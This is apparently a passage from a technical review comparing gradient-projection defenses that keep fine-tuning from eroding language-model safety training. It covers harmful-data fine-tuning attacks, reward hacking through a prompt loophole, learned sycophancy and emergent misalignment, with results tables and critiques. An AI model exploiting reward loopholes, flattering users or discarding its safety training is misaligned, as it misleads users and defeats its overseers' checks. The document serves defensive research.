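Fine-tuning services let customers train a provider's model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, address this with a one-sided version of PCGrad. The provider needs a small set of harmful prompts and a frozen copy of the original model. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g_user on a batch of the customer's data.
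2. Compute the gradient g_align of a safety loss on a batch of harmful prompts.
3. If g_user·g_align is negative, subtract from g_user its component along g_align.
4. Add ρg_align, with ρ = 1 by default, and give the sum to the optimizer.

The safety loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model's next-token probabilities to those of the model being trained. The model learns more from each example by matching the full set of probabilities than by imitating one written refusal. With ten safety examples, training with the KL loss left 4.6% of answers unsafe, compared with 31.5% for ordinary training on refusals.

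Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with LoRA on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task, of which 5 to 25% were harmful. They gave 100 safety examples to each defense that needed them. A safety classifier then judged the model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Method | Unsafe answers, average | Unsafe answers, 25% harmful data | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.4% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
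| Alternating between customer and safety data (Lisa) | 32.8% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| Safety examples mixed into the data (SafeInstr) | 22.8% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Safety instruction added only after training (PTST) | 11.7% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 4.0% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

The results were similar on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but it's unclear how much of the protection comes from the projection. The cosine between the customer and safety gradients was 0.02 for harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. Projection therefore removes 0.25% of the squared length of the customer's gradient in the second case and 2.6% in the third. Such small changes can add up over 1,000 training steps, but SafeGrad also adds the full safety gradient at every step, which pulls the model back toward its original answers.

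The KL loss also has zero gradient at the start of training, when the two models are identical, so the first step is not projected. The safety gradient appears only once the model has begun to drift, which means SafeGrad corrects drift as well as blocking it.

Yi and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to train on the sum of the customer loss and the KL loss without projecting. The nearest comparison uses written refusals instead of the KL loss. With 20% harmful data, this version of SafeGrad left 11.7% of answers unsafe, while mixing refusals into the training data left 32.7%. However, only about one in eleven examples in the mixed data is a safety example, whereas SafeGrad uses a whole safety batch at every step. The experiment therefore doesn't show that projection resolves the conflict better than a tuned weighted sum would.

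In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used SafeGrad as a baseline for their own defense, which changes attention patterns. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3-8B on grade-school mathematics, with up to 20% harmful data. SafeGrad lowered the average rate of unsafe answers only from 23.1% to 16.3%. On the same task, Yi and colleagues had reported a drop from 33.2% to 3.8% with Gemma.

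Part of this gap arises because Liu and colleagues used a different safety classifier, which flagged 15.1% of answers even after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. With 10% harmful data, it flagged 27.6% of answers after ordinary fine-tuning and 18.5% after SafeGrad, so SafeGrad prevented about 73% of the increase. This protection is still good, but weaker than in the original results. The two tests also used different models, learning rates and training lengths, so no single cause explains the difference.

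### Weakening a component instead of deleting it

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, argue that deleting every change in a safety-related subspace removes too much, because some of those changes make the model safer. They measure safety by having a second model, Llama Guard, score the model's answers to harmful prompts. They estimate the gradient of this score with respect to each weight matrix and keep the gradient's r strongest pairings E₁, …, E_r, with strengths σ₁, …, σ_r.

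Let cᵢ be the component of the proposed task update along Eᵢ. If cᵢ is positive, the update raises the safety score along that pairing, and ASCENT leaves it alone. If cᵢ is negative, ASCENT replaces it with

cᵢ / (1 + λwᵢ²)

where wᵢ is σᵢ divided by the square root of the sum of the squared strengths. For λ = 10 and cᵢ = −2, a pairing with weight 0.9 keeps −0.22, while one with weight 0.1 keeps −1.82. As λ grows, this approaches a one-sided projection. Every 16 steps, ASCENT also recomputes the pairings and adds a small update that raises the safety score directly.

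Qi and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks, which can also weaken safety training. In an ablation on two of the models, they added the parts of their method one at a time. The direct safety update lowered the success rate of attacks by an average of 13.4 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but it also lowered task performance by about three points. Weakening the harmful components of the task update brought the reduction in attack success to 20.2 points, and recomputing the pairings during training brought it to 24.4. The direct safety update therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement, though adding the parts in a different order could change that share. Weakening the harmful components also restored task performance, which is surprising because this step only removes something from the task update.

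### Protecting capabilities from safety training

Safety training can also make a model worse at other things. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the two objectives' roles, training the model on safety data and using the projection to protect its capabilities. Its method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), uses a small reference dataset for each capability, with 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.

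Every K steps, OGPSA computes the gradient of the loss on a batch from each reference dataset. It then removes the component of every safety gradient that lies in the span of these reference gradients, until it recomputes them.

The gradient g is the sum of a part inside the reference subspace and a part g⊥ orthogonal to it. Sun and colleagues prove that −g⊥ is the steepest descent direction among those that leave all the reference losses unchanged to first order. Any such direction v is orthogonal to the subspace, so g·v = g⊥·v. For v of length 1, this product is smallest when v points opposite to g⊥.

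The proof requires the reference losses to stay the same, but a developer would be happy to see them fall. Suppose the reference gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and the safety gradient is (2, −1, 2). Its inner products with the reference gradients are 2 and 1, so an ordinary step would lower both reference losses as well as the safety loss. OGPSA still reduces the gradient to (0, 0, 2), while PCGrad would leave it unchanged. OGPSA's projection gives up both improvements and cuts progress on safety from 9η to 4η.

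Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The table gives results for Qwen after supervised fine-tuning. The first two columns measure safety under jailbreak attacks and whether the model refuses toxic requests, and the last two measure factual recall and instruction following. GPM is an older gradient-projection method for learning tasks in sequence.

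| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 64.3 |
| Safety data only | 90.5 | 64.2 | 0.8 | 57.3 |
| With 10,000 general examples mixed in | 70.4 | 26.6 | 3.5 | 53.4 |
| GPM | 86.7 | 61.6 | 1.1 | 61.9 |
| OGPSA | 87.4 | 57.6 | 3.6 | 63.0 |

OGPSA kept most of the safety improvement and nearly all of the original instruction following. Sun and colleagues summarize ten benchmarks by the average percentage change from the original model, which is 39.1% for OGPSA and 33.9% for ordinary safety training. This average is misleading because it gives large weight to benchmarks where the original model scored low. OGPSA's whole lead comes from SimpleQA, where the two models differ by less than three percentage points. Without that benchmark, ordinary safety training would lead, at about 46% to 42%. In the individual scores,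 which have no error bars, OGPSA refuses somewhat less than ordinary safety training but is better at instruction following and recall, a trade many developers would accept.

The choice of reference data mattered less than one might expect. When Sun and colleagues replaced both datasets with 200 mathematics problems, the SimpleQA score still recovered to 3.4. This may be because training only on refusals teaches the model to decline questions in general, and the gradient of almost any set of answered questions opposes this. If so, OGPSA may mainly prevent excessive refusal, and it could be less effective at protecting capabilities unrelated to refusal.

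Refreshing the reference gradients was essential in this experiment. The run had about 234 steps, so refreshing every 30 steps meant computing the subspace eight times. When the subspace was computed only once, SimpleQA fell to 1.0 and IFEval to 58.0, close to the results without projection.

### Keeping only trusted directions

The methods so far remove a few directions and let training use the rest. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead allow only updates that resemble those from a run without a shortcut to exploit. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward through such a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. They restrict updates this way because the shortcut may not be known in advance.

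They first fine-tune the model briefly on clean, supervised examples and compute the singular value decomposition of each matrix's weight change. They keep the top K output directions as the columns of U. During reinforcement learning, they replace each matrix's gradient G with

UΛUᵀG

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of weights proportional to the singular values and adding up to 1. If the singular values are 6, 3 and 1, the gradient keeps 60%, 30% and 10% of its components along the three directions and nothing outside them. Because of these weights, the operation is a true projection only for K = 1. Input directions are unrestricted.

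Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 24,000 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The true reward is the model's score on problems without the loophole.

| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
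| Trusted directions, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With ordinary training, the model was exploiting the loophole almost fully within about 50 steps. K = 1, the tightest restriction, prevented reward hacking for all 400 steps, while K = 5 and K = 10 only delayed it until about step 200. If the stated batch size of 2,048 counts sampled answers, two epochs take about 190 steps, so the last column stops just before the method begins to fail with K = 5 and K = 10.

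Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it lacks a control run restricted to random directions. In a matrix with 2,000 outputs, K = 1 leaves the gradient only one output direction, which might slow the discovery of a loophole whichever direction is kept. Their evidence that the clean directions matter is indirect. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of the weight change had an average cosine similarity with itself of about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.6 in a run that hacked the reward. The larger change in direction could be the cause of the hacking or simply what learning a new behavior looks like.

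### Why AsFT penalizes the orthogonal component

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also protects safety training from harmful examples, but its method seems to contradict SafeGrad's. SafeGrad makes the customer's update orthogonal to a safety direction, while AsFT penalizes the part of the update that is orthogonal to such a direction.

SafeGrad and AsFT use different reference directions. SafeGrad uses the gradient of a safety loss, the direction in which a small step changes that loss fastest, so steps orthogonal to it leave the loss unchanged to first order. AsFT uses d, the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of the base model it came from. Yang and colleagues found that they could move the weights much farther along d than along a harmful direction before the model became unsafe. The tolerable distance was 0.129 along d and 0.010 along the harmful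 direction in Llama-2-7B, and 0.307 and 0.005 in Gemma-2-9B.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its harmfulness is y², plus |x| when x is negative. Safety training moved the model from (−3, 0) to (1, 0), a change of d = (4, 0). If fine-tuning then moves it to (1, 0.5), the gradient of harmfulness there is (0, 1). SafeGrad blocks further increases in y because they follow this gradient, and AsFT penalizes changes in y because they are orthogonal to d, but neither method restricts changes in x.

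With billions of weights, however, SafeGrad blocks only one direction at each step, while AsFT discourages all but one. AsFT also works at the starting point (1, 0), where the gradient of harmfulness is zero and SafeGrad therefore has nothing to project. But AsFT doesn't penalize movement along d in either direction, including back toward the unsafe base model.

AsFT adds λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖² to the loss, where ΔW is the weight change and C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ projects onto d. The penalty's effect depends on the shape of d. If d is a square weight matrix of full rank, C is the identity and the penalty is always zero. If d is a single long vector, nearly every update is almost orthogonal to it. Yang and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.008 between d and random directions, which would leave less than 0.01% of an update's squared length unpenalized, so the term would act almost like a penalty on the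 total size of the weight change.

AsFT's ablation doesn't rule this out. Penalizing only the component along d failed to reduce harmful answers, but that component is so small that removing it should make little difference whether or not d matters. AsFT also argues that harmful updates are special because their cosine with d is only 0.0006, lower than for random directions. The supporting table omits updates from harmless fine-tuning, which AsFT needs to spare. A run with an ordinary penalty on update size would show whether d matters.

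AsFT worked well in the original tests. With 10% harmful data in a news classification task, it lowered the average rate of harmful answers across four models from 43.1% to 7.6%, while accuracy fell only from 88.3% to 87.8%. It needs no safety examples. When the base model isn't available, Yang and colleagues use harmful data to find harmful directions and steer updates into the space orthogonal to them, which is close to SafeGrad's approach. On Llama-2-7B, 9.0% of answers were harmful with this variant, compared with 3.2% with standard AsFT and 14.8% with ordinary fine-tuning.

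When Liu and colleagues made all the weights trainable, AsFT protected safety about as well as SafeGrad. But on clean mathematics data, its accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 67.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. One would expect a penalty on nearly every direction to slow learning in this way, although AsFT was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning when 10% of the data was harmful.

### What each reference requires and costs

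| Method | Needed in advance | Reference recomputed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | Attribute label for every example | Every step | Training an adversary |
| SafeGrad | Harmful prompts and the original model | Every step | 3.8 times the memory-hours of ordinary fine-tuning |
| ASCENT | Harmful prompts and a safety judge | Every 16 steps | Gradients through the judge |
| OGPSA | About 200 examples per capability | Every 5 to 30 steps | 1.6 times the training time |
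| Trusted directions | Clean supervised examples | Never | A short extra training run |
| AsFT | Weights of the base model | Never | 3.6 times the training time in Liu and colleagues' test |

SafeGrad uses the most compute of the methods with reported figures. In Liu and colleagues' test, it took 1.47 hours, compared with 0.19 for ordinary fine-tuning. Using written refusals instead of the KL loss roughly halves the memory-hours, since the original model no longer has to run, but the fine-tuned model gives more unsafe answers. OGPSA processes only 11% more text than ordinary safety training, so most of its extra time must come from handling the gradients. For a model with 7 billion weights, each reference gradient takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per number.

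The best refresh interval depends on the training method. Sun and colleagues used 30 steps for supervised fine-tuning but 5 for direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Qi and colleagues chose 16 steps because the cosine between the old and new safety gradients stayed above 0.8 for that long in all 16 combinations of model and task. When they waited 24 steps, the success rate of attacks rose by 3.6 to 4.7 points. But the longer interval also meant fewer direct safety updates, so an outdated gradient may explain only part of the increase.

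AsFT and the trusted-direction method never update their references, yet both gave substantial protection. This makes sense if the danger is re-encoding, because restricting training to a fixed set of directions blocks most ways of learning the behavior, including ones nobody anticipated. The restriction also makes training less flexible, because a new task may need directions that neither the clean run nor the earlier safety training used.

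## How far and how long a projection holds

Gradient projection keeps a chosen quantity from changing while the model learns. The quantity might be a loss on safety examples, a loss on general abilities, or the strength of one pairing in a weight matrix. If the quantity is a loss, projection holds it steady only approximately and for one small step. Fine-tuning takes hundreds of steps, and most optimizers alter the projected gradient before applying it.

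### One small step and many

Let L be the loss to protect, g its gradient at the current weights θ, and u the change that one step makes to the weights. The Taylor expansion is

L(θ + u) = L(θ) + g·u + ½uᵀHu + smaller terms

Projecting g out of the step makes g·u zero, so L stays the same to first order, but the curvature term ½uᵀHu remains, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. Halving the step divides this term by four. Training then needs twice as many steps to move the weights equally far, so the total curvature error falls by half. A developer who recomputes g at every step can therefore make the total error as small as they like by lowering the learning rate.

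A projection that uses a stored gradient g can fail once the weights move. After they have moved by Δ, the true gradient is about g + HΔ, where H is the Hessian, so a step orthogonal to g can still have a component along HΔ, however short the step is.

Suppose the loss is L = ½(x² + y²), so the gradient at any point is (x, y). Training starts at (1, 0) and stores the gradient there, which is also (1, 0). It then takes ten steps in the same direction, all orthogonal to the stored gradient and each a tenth of its length. These steps lead to (1, 1), and the loss rises from 0.5 to 1.

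| Steps | Rise in loss, gradient recomputed every step | Rise in loss, gradient stored at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 0.1 | 10.5% | 100% |
| 20 steps of 0.05 | 5.1% | 100% |
| 100 steps of 0.01 | 1.0% | 100% |

*Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction like this to show that its bound on the drift can't be improved. If the curvature is at most β and the developer recomputes the gradient every r steps, the protected loss rises by at most ½βr times the sum of the squared step lengths. In the first row of the table, β is 1, r is 10 and the sum is 0.1, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the rise with the stored gradient. The stale gradient accounts for 0.45 of that rise and the curvature of the individual steps for 0.05.

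The example is a worst case because all the steps push in the same direction, so their errors add up. But real training has another source of error, since the examples used to compute g may not represent everything the developer wants to protect.

### Orthogonal gradient descent

The strongest guarantee for a stored reference comes from continual learning, which trains one network on a sequence of tasks without keeping the earlier data. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that stores gradients instead. After each task, the method computes the gradient of the network's score for the correct class on each of 200 training examples. It makes these gradients orthogonal to one another and removes any component along them from every gradient in later tasks.

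The method uses the gradient of the score because the gradient of the loss is close to zero on examples the network already fits well. SafeGrad has this problem at the start of training.

In one test by Farajtabar and colleagues, a small network learned to tell apart five pairs of handwritten digits, one pair after another. Its final accuracy on the first pair was 98.6% with projection and 88.2% with ordinary training. In another test, each task rotated the digits by a further 10 degrees, and accuracy on the unrotated digits was 75.6% with projection and 62.9% with ordinary training. They also report that projection works less well at high learning rates, which move the weights away from the point where the stored gradients are accurate. Projection and the methods they compared it with all fail badly when the tasks are very different, such as digits rotated by more than 90 degrees.

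Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that under two conditions the method forgets nothing about its training examples. One condition is that the network's output f is linear in its weights w:

f(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

When a model's output f(x; w) is linear in its weights w, its gradient for x is the same at every w, so the stored gradient ∇f(x; w₀) stays accurate throughout training. If every later step is orthogonal to that gradient, the output for x stays the same after any number of steps of any size. Very wide networks come close to this behavior. Preserving the outputs for every example also requires enough memory to store a gradient for each one.

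Abbana Bennani and colleagues tested how much staleness matters in practice by comparing the original method with a version that recomputes the gradients for old examples after each task. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Weights per training example | Forgetting, gradients stored once | Forgetting, gradients recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
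| Digits with shuffled pixels | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB200 bird photographs | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Recomputing the gradients helped only where the network had few weights per example, as the theory predicts. Part of the improvement may come from protecting more directions, since the algorithm adds the new gradients to the old ones. On the photographs, both versions still lost 13 to 22 points to forgetting, so recomputing the gradients isn't enough. Limited memory is a likely reason, because the theorem covers only the examples whose gradients the method stores.

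A stored gradient can become unreliable even in language models, which have far more weights than these networks. Sun and colleagues lost nearly all the benefit of their projection when they never refreshed its reference gradients. Each refresh also drew new reference examples, so wider coverage may explain some of the difference.

### The alignment-collapse argument

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that first-order protection of a model's safety training can't last. They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much the model's output probabilities change when the weights move in a given direction. Their theorem has three conditions:

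1. For safe answers, a few directions have large Fisher eigenvalues and the rest have almost none. These few directions span the sensitive subspace.
2. At the start, the fine-tuning gradient is nearly orthogonal to the sensitive subspace.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the gradient toward the sensitive subspace as training proceeds, at a rate of at least γ.

Under these conditions, they prove that gradient descent with very small steps moves the weights into the sensitive subspace by at least γt²/2 after time t, apart from small corrections. Harm grows with the square of this movement, so they conclude that harm grows at least as fast as t⁴.

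A model with two weights, x and y, shows the mechanism. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x + xy, and let y be the sensitive direction. At (0, 0) the gradient is (−1, 0), which is orthogonal to y. Training raises x. The gradient's y component equals x, so it becomes positive, and training then lowers y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2. If harm is ½y², it is about t⁴/8, so doubling the training time makes the harm about 16 times as large.

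Springer and colleagues infer that projection protects only temporarily, but their theorem applies to a model that starts out orthogonal and then trains without projection. If a developer instead removes the y component at every step in this example, y stays at zero throughout training.

Their better argument is that the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change, so a projection has to keep tracking them. The same example shows this if we change the harm to ½(y + ½x²)². At the start, y is still the only sensitive direction, but as x grows, x becomes sensitive too. The table gives the harm at t = 0.2.

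| Harm function | Ordinary training | y projected out at every step |
|---|---|---|
| ½y² | 0.0002 | 0 |
| ½(y + ½x²)² | 0.00000002 | 0.0002 |

In the second row, ordinary training happens to follow a curved path along which harm stays near zero, and a fixed projection forces the model off that path. A stale projection can therefore cause harm that training without a projection would have avoided.

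The second row is also a counterexample to the t⁴ law. It meets all three conditions, yet harm under ordinary training grows only as t⁸. The proof of the law subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the resulting lower bound can be negative.

The experiments don't test the projection claim either, because Springer and colleagues didn't project any gradients or track harm during training. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had a judge score the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning on 100 grade-school math problems, the score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 for Qwen3-1.7B but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for LLaMA-3.2-3B. They also measured how much each final weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. In full fine-tuning, the overlap mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones, but with LoRA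 it had no clear relationship to harm.

Other work supports the idea that the sensitive directions move. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that harmless fine-tuning concentrates safety-related curvature in the feed-forward modules of late layers. But it finds that safety training leaves this curvature lower than in the baseline, which fits poorly with the premise that safety depends on unusually sharp directions.

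### Protecting almost every direction

A fixed projection can hold through a long run if it covers enough directions. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) compute the singular value decomposition of each original weight matrix and protect the top 99% of its input and output directions. Their method, Subspace Tuning, allows only changes that map the remaining input directions to the remaining output directions. In a square matrix, that leaves one in 10,000 pairings of input and output directions free to change.

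In the Subspace Tuning experiments, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were trained on science questions for five epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score on general benchmarks by 30 to 40 points. With Subspace Tuning, models with at least 8 billion parameters stayed within about one point of their original scores and learned the new task better than with ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that a projection can preserve general abilities through training on thousands of examples, although the experiments did not measure resistance to an unwanted trait.

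Refreshing the directions had the opposite effect from the one Sun and colleagues saw. When Chavan and colleagues recomputed them from the current weights every 10 steps, the model learned the new task better but lost another 3 to 5 points of general ability. The results differ because the methods protect different things. Sun and colleagues protect a loss, whose gradient changes, so an old gradient protects it less and less. Chavan and colleagues protect part of the original matrix, and each refresh replaces that part with a slightly different one, which lets the matrix drift a little further from where it started.

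### What the optimizer does to a projected gradient

With plain gradient descent, the step is a multiple of the gradient, so projecting a direction out of the gradient also removes it from the step. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and divides each coordinate by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. It therefore scales coordinates differently if their gradient histories differ.

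For example, removing the direction (1, 1) from the gradient (3, 1) leaves (1, −1). If Adam scales the first coordinate by one half and the second by one, the step is proportional to (0.5, −1). Its inner product with (1, 1) is −0.5, so the step again has a component along the removed direction, but with the opposite sign. Rescaling can't restore a removed direction that lies along a single coordinate, such as (1, 0), because a scaled zero is still zero, but concept directions almost never line up with single weights.

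Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found little leakage in their medical model. Across its 196 LoRA sites, the average alignment between the finished weight change and the removed pairing was 0.718 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 with GRASP. The mean reduction was 49-fold, with a range of 18-fold to 515-fold across the sites. An alignment of 0.015 means the removed pairing makes up about 0.02% of the squared size of the weight change.

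Chavan and colleagues found much more leakage. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on eight examples for 60 Adam steps, applying the projection at different points. They measured damage as the increase in loss on unrelated sentences.

| Where the projection applies | Share of weight change in protected directions | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98% | 13.0 |
| Gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
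| Step, after Adam | 0% | 0.13 |
| Both | 0% | 3.28 |

The two measurements are compatible. Adam's rescaling scatters part of the step into many directions. These scattered changes nearly always miss the one pairing per matrix that GRASP removes, but they nearly always violate the constraint in Subspace Tuning, which forbids all but one pairing in 10,000.

The damage in the last row may come from longer steps. Adam adjusts for the size of the gradient, so it enlarges a gradient that projection has made small. Applying the projection only after Adam keeps the step short.

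Momentum, the running average of past gradients, causes no leakage by itself if the projection is fixed and active from the first step, because an average of projected gradients has no component in the removed directions (*Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning*, 2026). If the developer switches the projection on partway through training or changes its directions, the average still contains gradients from before the change. With Adam's usual momentum setting, 35% of their contribution remains after ten steps. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute their leakage to these older gradients, but GRASP projects from the first step, so rescaling and LoRA's structure are more likely causes.

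Weight decay multiplies the trained weights by a number slightly below one at every step. In full fine-tuning, this also shrinks the protected part of the matrix. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, that part shrinks by only 0.1% over 1,000 steps, but a developer who wants an exact constraint has to include the decay in the update before projecting it. With LoRA, the decay acts on the added matrices, so it doesn't change the original weights.

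### Projecting the final update

One remedy is to compute the optimizer's step from the full gradient, then project that step before applying it. This removes the effects of rescaling, momentum and weight decay, and Chavan and colleagues recommend it. But Ma and colleagues got the opposite result when they protected a loss.

Mistral-7B was fine-tuned to label the sentiment of sentences with codes, and was tested on old questions it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. Each of the 128 training steps used one gradient, computed from 48 old examples, to remove any component of the update that would raise the loss on those examples. The table gives averages over eight runs. The small set has 23 questions and the larger sets have 60 each. An answer counts as correct only if it matches exactly and stops where it should.

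| Training | Old answers kept, small set | Old answers kept, larger sets |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Projection before Adam | 97.8% | 54.6% |
| Projection after Adam | 7.1% | 3.7% |
| 10% old examples, no projection | 97.8% | 74.0% |

Projection after Adam satisfied the constraint on the actual steps but protected almost nothing. One direction is a tiny part of a step with millions of coordinates, so removing it exactly may change very little. Projection before Adam also alters the running averages that determine later steps, which may be why it had a larger effect. The old behavior still did not hold steady, since the model had kept only 29.9% of the small set by step 16, though it recovered the rest later.

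A developer who wants to keep part of a weight matrix unchanged should therefore project the final step. To protect a loss, it makes sense to try projecting the gradient and projecting the final step in separate runs, along with a run that mixes in old examples, which did at least as well here as either projection.

### LoRA's two factors

LoRA trains B and A, while the constraint concerns their product. A step changes the product to

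(B + dB)(A + dA) = BA + dB·A + B·dA + dB·dA

A projection based on derivatives can cancel the two middle terms along the removed pairing, but not the last one. Suppose the component to hold fixed is the product of one number from B and one from A, both equal to 1. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the product unchanged to first order, but its actual value falls from 1 to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

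Projecting the steps of B and A separately doesn't solve this, but correcting B after each step does. If u and v are the removed output and input directions, the developer replaces B with

B − u(uᵀBAv)(Av)ᵀ / ‖Av‖²

which makes uᵀBAv exactly zero, whatever the optimizer did. It requires only a few products of matrices with vectors.

Another solution is to build the constraint into the trained weights. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) writes the weight change as UMVᵀ, where U and V contain only allowed output and input directions and stay frozen. Training changes only the small matrix M. Every M satisfies the constraint, so it holds with any optimizer. Starting LoRA in the allowed directions doesn't guarantee this, because training can move B and A out of them. The drawback of freezing U and V is that the model can't learn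 new output or input directions during the run.

### A fixed number and a changing behavior

With these corrections, GRASP's constraint could hold exactly for a whole training run. The quantity it fixes, uᵀWv, is linear in the weights, so it has no curvature and its gradient stays constant. But the developer cares about the model's behavior, which depends on all the weights and is far from linear in them.

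If uᵀWv is 0.5 and the layer's input has a component of 1 along v, the pairing adds 0.5 to the output along u. If earlier layers learn to raise that component to 4, the pairing adds 2, even though W has not changed. The model can re-encode the behavior this way, or through other input directions or later layers.

In Nadaf's experiment with eight shared directions, the constraint held almost perfectly but misalignment barely fell. GRASP's success on insecure code shows that holding the right numbers fixed can be enough, but a developer can't tell from the accuracy of the constraint whether those numbers are the right ones.

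Protecting a loss comes closer to protecting a behavior, but a loss is an average over many tokens, while a model's answer depends on each token it picks. If the right token's score is 0.2 above the runner-up's, lowering the first and raising the second by just over 0.1 each reverses their order, and one wrong token can spoil an answer. The average loss may barely change, or may even fall because other tokens improved. In an earlier experiment by Ma and colleagues, all 8,192 projected updates satisfied the constraint within the set tolerance, including in runs that recomputed the gradient at every step. After training, the Mistral models still failed about 96% of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

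## Choosing a method and testing what it removed and kept

A projection can remove exactly what it was meant to remove and still protect a model less than a simpler defense, such as adding a few hundred examples of good behavior to the training data. Any defense also looks good if it makes the model learn less, so a fair comparison needs models that learned the task equally well. Few experiments compare projection with simple defenses this way, and their results are mixed.

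### Output penalties and added data

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to use a small set of good examples, called alignment data. Two penalized changes in the model's behavior on this data, one by its output probabilities (a KL penalty) and the other by its activations. A third projected the task gradient orthogonal to the gradient on the alignment data. The other four were training on a mixture of task data and alignment data, direct preference optimization (DPO), and two methods that restrict LoRA's weight changes to chosen subspaces.

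In the first test, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, with about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers as alignment data. They wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but answered general questions well. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs. Mixing in the alignment data slightly reduced general alignment, and giving that data more weight improved alignment but weakened performance on the medical task. SafeGrad had no control run with the KL loss alone, and this test partly makes up for that. A KL penalty without projection did better than projection without a KL penalty.

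Projection did better in the second test. Azarbal and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to find greatest common divisors. Every answer that users proposed in the training data was correct, so the training examples only showed agreement, and the model learned to confirm wrong answers too. The alignment data consisted of corrections to false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and low sycophancy, but the 95% confidence intervals were wide even with six runs per method.

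The choice of alignment data also mattered, because only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject. Gradient projection has the same limit, since it protects only what the reference gradient measures.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, provide a baseline for judging projection, though they didn't test it themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. The table averages their results over the four datasets, with one run for each. The last column measures the narrow misbehavior the model was supposed to learn.

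| Defense | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| 5% random chat data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected chat data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

They selected chat data whose answers were much harder for misaligned models to predict than for the original model. The misaligned models came from the other three subjects, so the selection didn't depend on the dataset under test. They also removed refusals, which had made the fine-tuned models less coherent. Adding the selected data cut general misalignment by about 95% without weakening performance on the narrow task. On insecure code alone, the rate fell from 4.0% to 0.3%. GRASP cut the rate from 4.0%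 to zero in a larger model, but the difference between the two results is too small and the setups are too different to rank the methods.

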